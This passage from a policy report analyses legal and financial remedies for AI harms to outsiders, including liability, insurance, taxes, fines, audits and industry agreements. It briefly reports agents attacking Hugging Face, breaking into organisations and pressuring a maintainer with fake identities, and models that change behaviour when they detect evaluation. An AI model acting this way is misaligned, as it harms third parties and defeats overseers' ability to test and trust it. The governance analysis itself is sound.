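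People choose whether to sign an open letter, so we cannot infer what the rest of the staff believed from thirteen signatories, six of them anonymous. Later letters, such as *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, have the same problem. Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, but many of them stood to lose money if he did not come back. An anonymous survey of all employees at a frontier developer would avoid both problems. It could ask whether they had seen safety work cut short and who had wanted it cut. It would also reach employees who had seen nothing wrong, who have little reason to write a letter.

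## Remedies that make companies pay: liability, insurance and taxes

A company can pay for harm to outsiders afterwards, through damages, or beforehand, through insurance premiums, deposits and taxes. Damages make a company careful only if victims can bring a claim, prove it and collect the money. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes an "unlikely coalition" that wants AI companies to be legally responsible when their systems attack others without the companies' knowledge. The law already makes AI companies pay in some cases.

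### Who is liable today

American victims mostly rely on state law that predates AI. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the company owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused his injury. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could exclude many businesses that lose income in a cyberattack. Causation may become harder to prove as AI agents delegate work to one another. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who expects that one agent may divide a task among thousands of others. Nobody could then easily tell which decision caused the damage.

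Product liability can be easier for victims, because the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it was careful. But a court must first accept that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.ai go ahead. Megan Garcia had sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of Character.ai's chatbots, died by suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). The companies agreed to settle several families' lawsuits in early 2026, so these cases are unlikely to produce a ruling from a higher court.

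OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued the company, and *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports its argument that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss the case in November, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). If OpenAI wins its argument that ChatGPT is not a product, victims of a user's crime will have to show that the company itself was careless.

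That is easier if someone warned the company. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes the case of a woman who says she reported a man who was using ChatGPT while stalking her. She alleges that OpenAI called her report extremely serious but did not restrict his account. Her claim tests whether a developer owes a duty of care to someone who is not its customer.

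The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. Hugging Face could not have used the directive, because it is a company and the agents that attacked it were not on the market. The European Commission withdrew a proposal to make carelessness by AI companies easier to prove, so claims based on carelessness still depend on each country's law.

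### States as plaintiffs

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack avoids some of these obstacles because it does not depend on one victim's claim for damages. According to IBTimes UK, the suit accuses OpenAI of unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The California Attorney General's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), makes the externality argument directly when it states that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves".

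The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on this argument. Plaintiffs can recover large sums through a nuisance claim without tracing each injury. In 2019, for example, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint. But California also has a financial interest in the industry's success. The Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI, half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

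Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Its Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Limited liability does not protect a manager who is sued for his own wrongful acts.

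Character.ai shows that winning or settling a case may not be enough, because the company may be unable to pay. Once valued at $1 billion, it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that court papers put both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. Besides facing lawsuits, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.ai's intellectual property. The company hoped to settle the remaining private and government claims together through the bankruptcy, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several states were still suing it. The families who settled earlier had an advantage because Google, which could certainly pay, was also a defendant.

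### Strict liability

The example in the section on economic theory was a developer worth $1 trillion that earns an extra $20 billion by shipping early, which adds a 1 per cent chance of $10 trillion of harm to others. The developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $10 billion, while the expected harm to others is $100 billion. A remedy would have to close this $90 billion gap or change the decision in another way.

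American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* sets out the six factors they weigh:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- whether the activity is in common use
- whether it suits the place where it happens
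- how much it is worth to the community

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI is ultrahazardous because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. If that is true, negligence law may leave victims unpaid when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne) raises this problem.

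Some recent incidents fit the category better than ordinary chatbot use. Mondaq describes tests at Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. Few people run such tests, while hundreds of millions use chatbots, so a court could apply strict liability to the testing of hacking agents without applying it to every AI product. The developer would reply that better isolation can remove the risk, which would be a reason to apply negligence instead.

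Strict liability would help victims when the developer can afford to compensate them. It would not change the decision in the example, which already assumed strict liability. It also works only if there is an owner to sue. Weinstock and his colleagues compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law, under which owners were liable for harm done by their dogs but no one was liable for harm done by a wild fox. They compare the fox to a freely available model that thousands of developers have copied and changed.

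### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe too large to compensate. A court would add them when a developer causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, but only if the accident and the catastrophe had related causes. For example, the damages could apply if an agent escapes from a test, but not if a chatbot misquotes a train fare.

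Suppose that shipping early also adds a 20 per cent chance of a smaller accident that costs others $5 billion. If p is the chance of the catastrophe, H its cost, V the company's worth and q the chance of the smaller accident, the extra award that closes the gap is:

p × (H − V) ÷ q = 1% × $9 trillion ÷ 20% = $450 billion

The developer is worth $1 trillion, so it can pay the $450 billion award. Its expected cost rises by 20% × $450 billion = $90 billion, so it waits. But if the chance of a smaller accident were only 5%, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion to raise the expected cost by the same amount, and the developer would again be unable to pay. The method therefore works only for catastrophes that are likely to be preceded by a smaller accident for which the developer can pay the award.

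American law is a large obstacle to these awards. The award in the example is 90 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would be $45 billion and would add only $9 billion to the expected cost. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil would not require for these awards.

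Judges and juries would also have to guess the chance of a disaster that did not happen. An estimate of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would cut the award from $450 billion to $45 billion. Weil's supporters can answer that ordinary damages award nothing for this risk, which treats the chance as zero and is probably less accurate. Concealment is a harder objection to answer, because a company facing a $450 billion award would have a strong reason not to tell the victims. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know until Anthropic called them, according to Mondaq. The rule would therefore need separate inspections and a heavier penalty for hiding an incident.

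### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made private nuclear power insurable in the United States by limiting what the industry could owe after an accident. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds roughly $15 billion. Congress decides how to handle any costs above that total. The operators' insurance also covers the companies that built and supplied the plant, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault.

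Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developer would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would owe damages, which would reduce litigation. Governments would cover losses that no insurer could.

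Trout argued that a legal limit on damages would increase what victims receive if it were set well above what the company owns and backed by compulsory insurance. Without such insurance, bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect. He also thought that raising the limit far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

These two conditions conflict for a company worth $1 trillion. A limit of $200 billion would cut the developer's expected loss in the example from $10 billion to $2 billion and make early release more attractive. A limit above $1 trillion would avoid this, but insurers could cover only a small part of it. Lawmakers could keep strict and exclusive liability and compulsory insurance, and set the limit no lower than the developer's worth.

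### An insurer for catastrophes only

In his later article, Trout worries less about what developers can afford and more about what insurers can make them do. Existing policies probably pay for most small AI accidents but exclude many catastrophic ones. He therefore argues for requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, rather than a broad mandate with low limits. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would provide the cover. The law would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they leave no outsider to check the developer's work.

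Trout prefers a single insurer because competing insurers may charge too little to win customers, and each may hope that another will pay for safety research. In a mutual, developers pay for one another's accidents, so they all have reason to want strict inspections.

The premium alone would give the developer little reason to buy the safeguard from the earlier example, which costs $6 billion and halves the risk. Suppose the mutual provides $20 billion of cover, about the commercial maximum. At a 1 per cent risk, a fair premium is $200 million, so the safeguard would save the developer only $100 million. But if the law barred releases without insurance, the mutual could refuse cover until the developer bought the safeguard. The developer would then pay $6 billion to protect a $20 billion gain. A mandate of this kind works mainly as a licensing system, with the insurer as a private inspector.

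The obvious weakness is that the developers would own their inspector. Because the mutual would have only a handful of members, they might agree to demand little from one another, and one accident could use up its money. Trout points to the American nuclear industry's safety institute. When a utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to the federal regulator, and the utility's two most senior executives lost their jobs. But that institute had a powerful regulator behind it, and Trout does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

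### Pricing a risk with no loss record

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. Suppose five developers have each worked for four years without a catastrophe. By the usual statistical standard, those 20 company-years are consistent with an annual risk from zero to about 14 per cent. The fair premium for $20 billion of cover could therefore be as much as about $2.8 billion a year.

An insurer can instead estimate how likely each step leading to an accident is. Suppose a developer loses control of agents in 80 tests a year. If one such escape in 10,000 caused a $20 billion loss, the annual risk would be about 0.8 per cent and the fair premium about $160 million. If one in 1,000 caused that loss, the premium would be about ten times as high. The insurer can count the escapes, but it has to judge how many would end in disaster, and an error in that judgement changes the premium more than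 any discount for good behaviour.

Trout examines four other markets in which insurers have dealt with catastrophes: nuclear power, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. These markets do not all point the same way:

- **Nuclear power.** Insurers had no record of reactor accidents when they began. They pooled their money, modelled how a plant might fail and sent engineers to inspect it. Three Mile Island cost them about $71 million, but with so few accidents nobody can say whether the premiums were right.
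- **Terrorism.** After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. They returned in large numbers only after Congress agreed in 2002 to share very large losses. The government made the cover available without making the risk easier to predict.
- **Pandemics.** Insurers and modelling companies offered pandemic cover to businesses before 2020, but very few bought it. Compulsory insurance would solve this problem, which was a lack of buyers more than a lack of prices.
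- **Cyberattacks.** Insurers competed for customers in the 2010s with little data and short questionnaires. When ransom attacks surged around 2020, they raised prices sharply and began to demand basic protections, such as a second step when staff log in.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that the same approach will make AI safe, based on experience in cybersecurity. With Daniel Woods, they had earlier found that lawyers often control the investigation after a breach and discourage written reports, because a court could later make the company hand them over. Insurers then learn too little about which protections work, so the fear of liability that is supposed to make companies careful can also hide information that would make them safer.

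Trout's single insurer would remove the competition that kept cyber premiums too low, and a law could make developers give it their incident reports. But the insurer would still struggle with how quickly AI models change. An inspector can learn from a reactor because it runs for decades on much the same design, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November. The insurer could probably require developers to provide good isolation and prompt reporting for every model, but it could not know whether a $200 million premium was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

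### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one AI company cannot pay for the harm it causes, the rest of the industry should cover the shortfall. The proposal is modeled on American state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor. If five developers were each worth $1 trillion and one caused a $10 trillion accident, that developer would pay the first $1 trillion and the other four would pay up to $4 trillion more. Victims would receive half of their losses instead of a tenth.

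The developer at fault would still expect to lose only $10 billion, so it would want to ship. But each of its four rivals would also expect to lose $10 billion from a release that earns them nothing. Together they could pay the developer $25 billion to wait and still be $15 billion better off. Friedman thinks it more realistic that the companies would agree on audits and common safety practices, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, and set up a mutual insurer that charges careless members more. The law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules.

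Friedman addresses the objection that a company might take more risks if its rivals will pay for the harm. He thinks the company should normally lose everything it owns before its rivals owe anything, so that it gains nothing from their money. He allows exceptions because a developer that goes bankrupt might have been close to an important safety discovery, or might sell its technology to someone more reckless. A company kept out of bankruptcy could be required to repay its rivals over time.

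The formula for sharing the cost is a weaker part of the plan. Friedman suggests basing each company's share on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to check, but they reflect a company's size more than how careful it is. A developer that used extra computing power for safety tests could owe more for doing so.

The pool might also be much smaller when victims needed it, because an accident that turned the public against AI would reduce the value of all five companies. If each lost half its value, the pool would fall to $2.5 trillion. Friedman acknowledges that the plan depends on courts finding someone liable. Rivals would also need to see one another's test results, which are valuable secrets. Even so, the companies understand the technology better than any outsider, and the rule would give them a reason to use that knowledge.

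### Taxes, bonds and shareholders

A tax can charge for risk before an accident happens. In the example, the developer already expects to lose $10 billion, so a $90 billion tax on early release would make it take the full expected harm into account. But the government would have to estimate the risk correctly. If it estimated 0.1 per cent when the true risk was 1 per cent, the tax would be $9 billion. The developer's expected cost would then be $19 billion, and it would release early.

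A practical tax would probably fall on something easy to observe, such as computing power. This would make AI development more expensive without rewarding care, because careful and careless developers would pay the same tax on each chip. It would also make safety tests more expensive, since they use chips too. Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes can also block a worthwhile release, because the developer still ignores what users gain. A government could correct this by paying developers for the wider benefits, but it would have to estimate those as well as the harm.

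Compulsory bonds worked well for small Texas oil companies that could not pay for ordinary damage. A bond cannot make a $1 trillion company lose more than $1 trillion, but it keeps money available for victims if the rest of the company's value disappears. Regulators could also keep part of the bond each time an agent escapes or a report is late. At $100 million each, 80 escapes would cost the developer $8 billion long before any catastrophe.

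Lawmakers could instead reduce the protection that limited liability gives shareholders. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders should owe their proportional share of damages the company cannot pay. In the example, a fund that owns 7 per cent of the developer could owe $630 billion of the $9 trillion the developer cannot pay. The main objection is that shares would pass to foreigners whom courts cannot reach, or to people with no assets to pay damages. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that the law could bind whoever held the shares when the danger became known, so they could not escape liability by selling afterwards.

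A milder version applied to many American banks until the 1930s. Their shareholders could lose their investment and then owe a similar amount again. Benjamin Esty found in *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking* (1998) that banks under stricter liability held fewer risky assets. A historical comparison cannot fully account for how banks choose their customers and shareholders, but the result agrees with the evidence from polluting subsidiaries. Such a rule would give investors a direct reason to press for caution, whereas the other remedies do so only by threatening the company's value.

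The table shows how the proposals would apply to the developer in the example, assuming that courts find the developer liable and that every risk estimate is correct.

| Remedy | Developer's expected loss | Does it ship to gain $20 billion? | Most that victims of the catastrophe could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $10 billion | Yes | $1 trillion |
| Punitive damages of $450 billion for a smaller accident | $101 billion | No | $1 trillion |
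| Liability limited to $200 billion | $2 billion | Yes | $200 billion, unless the government adds more |
| Compulsory cover of $20 billion | $10.2 billion | Only if the insurer agrees | $1.02 trillion |
| Shared residual liability among five firms | $10 billion, plus $40 billion for rivals | Unless its rivals prevent it | $5 trillion |
| Tax of $90 billion | $100 billion | No | $1 trillion, plus any tax money set aside |
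| Shareholders owe their investment twice | $20 billion | Indifferent | $2 trillion |
| Shareholders owe everything | Up to $100 billion | No, if they can pay | Up to $10 trillion |

### When nobody is left to collect

Strict liability, a shared pool and unlimited shareholder liability would all cost the company nothing in the event of human extinction, because no victims or courts would be left. Insurance would not help either, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so the fair premium for that part of the risk is zero. Trout accepts that extinction is uninsurable, but expects that preventing smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible where the same failure could cause both, as with escaped agents, but not where the danger has no smaller version.

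Charges collected in advance could still deter a developer, because they do not depend on anyone surviving. But a government would have to set the amount. If it valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the charge for a release with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone would be $80 million. The charge would rise to $80 billion at one in a million and $8 trillion at one in 10,000, which is more than any developer could pay.

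Experts disagree too much to settle on such a figure. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 per cent, and also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of more than 50 per cent. These estimates concern AI as a whole, not one release. But a government that attributed even a small part of that risk to a single model would set a charge nobody could pay, which would have the same effect as forbidding the release.

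## Remedies that limit what companies may decide alone

A government willing to set a charge no developer could pay can instead restrict the release directly. The restriction addresses the first of the four claims, that much of the harm falls on outsiders, by preventing some of that harm. A fine for breaking the restriction addresses the second claim, because the company then pays something for the risk it takes. But both work only if someone outside the company can find out what it is doing.

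### Laws on frontier developers

The European Union has the strongest powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under these binding rules, developers of very capable models must have their models tested by outside experts, monitor them after release and report serious incidents.

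The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their models had caused and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that formal investigations could follow. She said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report cannot reveal an incident the developer has missed. The EU AI Act has forced companies to answer questions, but there is no evidence yet that it has made a model safer.

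In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws let each company write its own framework. Many companies say only that they "may consider" a pause, so continuing without one would not break that commitment.

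Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws to do so. Two Californian bills deal with the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. AB 1405, as drafted that year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

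Congress has not passed an equivalent law. In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a developer when catastrophe is imminent. These orders would come closest to a power to stop a release.

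The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how such a power can work. Rost rates its accountability as strong because it reviews medical devices before sale and can order recalls or withdraw its approval. By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. But most of them did one narrow task that reviewers could assess, and none used generative AI.

### A fine compared with an early release

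Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, or $6.75 billion a month. If the company released a model a month early, breaking one rule for 30 days, and this raised that month's sales by 10 per cent (an invented figure), it would bring in an extra $675 million.

| Law | Maximum fine | Fine as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.15% |
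| FRONTIER Act (proposed), $1 million a day | $30 million | 4.4% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $81 billion | $2.43 billion | 360% |

The Californian fine is too small to affect this decision. A court would need to find 675 violations to cancel the gain, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as one. The law may work better through publicity, or by giving an injured person evidence that the company fell short of its own standards.

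A developer that considers only profit would wait if it thought the chance of the maximum European fine was above about 28 per cent. That maximum depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the company's turnover had been a tenth as large that year, the maximum would be $243 million, less than the gain from not waiting even if the fine were certain. The effect of restricting sales does not depend on the previous year's turnover. If Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue (also an invented share), losing that market for one month would cost it $1.35 billion.

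### Auditors, and who pays them

Audits address the fourth claim, that companies give way to pressure, because managers who cut a test short would have to explain it to someone who does not work for them. Few safety frameworks provide for such audits. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving even an internal auditor. Sam Liccardo, a Californian congressman, says that large developers and safety advocates both favour audits (quoted in Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

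The auditor's independence is harder to secure, because auditors have a reason to please a developer that can replace them. Under the draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act, developers would have hired licensed auditors every six months and given them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

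Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

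The researchers made several changes at once, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. Auditors can also measure smoke with an instrument, but they have none that measures whether an AI model is dangerous. Still, this is direct evidence that independent auditors can reduce harm to outsiders, and the arrangement would be easy to copy. Each developer could pay a fee to a regulator, which would choose the auditor. An audit costing $20 million (an invented figure) would take 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act's weaker approach, Congress's own auditors would report each year on whether the AI auditors are independent.

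Auditors may also be unable to judge what they see. Rost points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's internal workings and training records does not solve this. Auditors could still check whether the developer followed its procedures, protected its systems and reported its incidents. Those checks would have been useful in 2026, when several incidents involved badly configured tests.

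### Private regulators in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they volunteer for audits. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. If a developer chose one of these bodies, met its standards and passed a yearly audit, nobody could sue the developer for damages when a user misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable for its own use of models, so OpenAI could still have been sued over the attack on Hugging Face.

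Ball argues that intelligence is like electricity or the telephone network, which people can misuse in countless ways. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. He also considers lawsuits a poor way to compensate people, since victims receive only about half of the money awarded, compared with about 85 per cent under the American scheme for people injured by vaccines.

Developers might choose the most lenient private body. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Two developers certified by the same lax body would therefore each have a reason to worry about the other. The threat would be less credible if one body certified most of the industry, because the commission might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. Ball also acknowledges that the experts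 a private body needs would often come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. He suggests making them sell those shares or limiting how many former industry employees a body may hire.

Ball's proposal would strengthen outside checks but weaken the incentive that liability provides. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital would normally have no claim against the developer, so its safety would depend on the private body's standards. Ball suggests lawmakers could limit the protection from liability to harms below a threshold such as $500 million. But that would remove liability for the smaller harms, which a large developer can pay for in full, while keeping it for larger ones, including catastrophes that no developer could pay for.

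### Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

Evaluators embedded in a company see tests and deadlines as they happen, so they can catch quick decisions that an annual auditor might miss. The American nuclear regulator has kept its own resident inspectors at power plants since the 1970s. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026, however, would be there because the companies had agreed to it. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, which is evidence that outside evaluators can detect problems, but not that they could stop a release.

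Employees already have the access that evaluators need. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would have covered all employees and contractors, but DLA Piper explains that it would have protected them only when they reported a violation of federal law. Few federal laws deal with frontier AI, so an employee who reported a dangerous but lawful release would have had no protection. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July left out even this limited protection, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

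Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal may also not be enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds studied in health care, where a whistleblower can receive part of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Other differences between the industries may explain part of that gap, but a reward could matter a great deal to AI staff whose shares would fall in value after a scandal.

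### Limits in company law

Mission trusts, safety committees and wider duties for directors address the third and fourth claims. They reduce investors' power over a company or give its directors a legal right to resist investors' pressure, but they do not make the company pay for harm.

The evidence on widening directors' duties beyond shareholders is discouraging. Many American states allow, but do not require, directors to consider employees, customers and local communities when someone offers to buy the company. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms under these laws. Directors won higher prices for shareholders and benefits for executives, but very little for anyone else. A public benefit corporation's directors do have a duty to balance these interests, but in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI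 are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, so a hospital harmed by a cyberattack cannot.

It is also hard to tell whether a safety committee works. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company is governed, because the law does not require companies to publish much.

The main objection to these limits is that the people who grant them can usually remove them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy, and its founders can overrule its trust if the employees support them. OpenAI's safety committee is better protected because its power to halt a release rests partly on an agreement with California's attorney general, which OpenAI cannot change alone. A law could extend this protection by requiring a regulator's consent before any frontier developer weakened its trust or committee. It could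 also let an attorney general sue when directors ignored the company's public purpose. Both changes would make it harder for founders to abandon a limit when it started to cost them money.

### Agreements to slow down

A company that limits itself still faces pressure from its rivals. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) therefore proposed three steps: embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. This step is the least burdensome of the three, since an evaluator's findings delay a model only if someone acts on them.

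On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising to adopt internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Like the pledge on electricity costs that many of them signed in March, the accord has no legal force, and a company that breaks it faces only embarrassment. If every signatory keeps its word, each can be more confident that its rivals are taking care. Judging by the race models, that would reduce the temptation to cut corners, but the accord does not commit anyone to a slower pace.

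An agreement between AI companies to slow down could be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more for less. Felstead discusses a plan for all developers to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold, and lists restricting output among its legal risks. Sharing test results could also reveal companies' plans to their rivals. In 2024 Anthropic asked the government for guidance on what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. That year the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

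The obstacle is real but does not excuse every failure to slow down. Anthropic needed no permission when it postponed training its next model in November, because it acted alone. Competitors can also share some safety information through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Congress could exempt specified agreements on testing and pauses, with a regulator present to keep the companies from discussing prices. It could also set the limit itself, since obeying the same law is not an agreement between companies.

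### How companies influence the rules

American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a rule they could not lawfully agree on among themselves. AI companies can therefore jointly ask the government for rules that bind all of them, but they can also ask for weaker rules.

AI companies have both supported and opposed laws that would limit their discretion. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, while Anthropic said that the amended version would probably do more good than harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year. In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for very large harms if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

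Investors also openly fund political campaigning. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants national AI rules instead of stricter state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in many AI companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future is some of the clearest evidence that investors press for fewer limits on AI companies, although they press politicians rather than company managers.

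The main dispute is over whether federal law should override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add one to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By May 2026 large technology companies were increasingly lobbying for a single national standard, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports. A draft federal bill published the next month would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models. These included a Californian requirement to publish summaries of training data, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). LawAI, a research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt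 so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing its override of state laws.

OpenAI has also asked for national safety rules. In June 2026 it published a plan that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September it called for these rules to be mandatory.

This may be self-serving. One federal law is cheaper to follow than many state laws, and companies may find it easier to influence. OpenAI made its September call after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when supporting regulation could improve its reputation. But it had published its plan a month before the attack, so the attack cannot fully explain its support. A company that wants to be careful without losing customers also has good reason to want rules that bind its rivals, as the earlier example of two competing developers showed.

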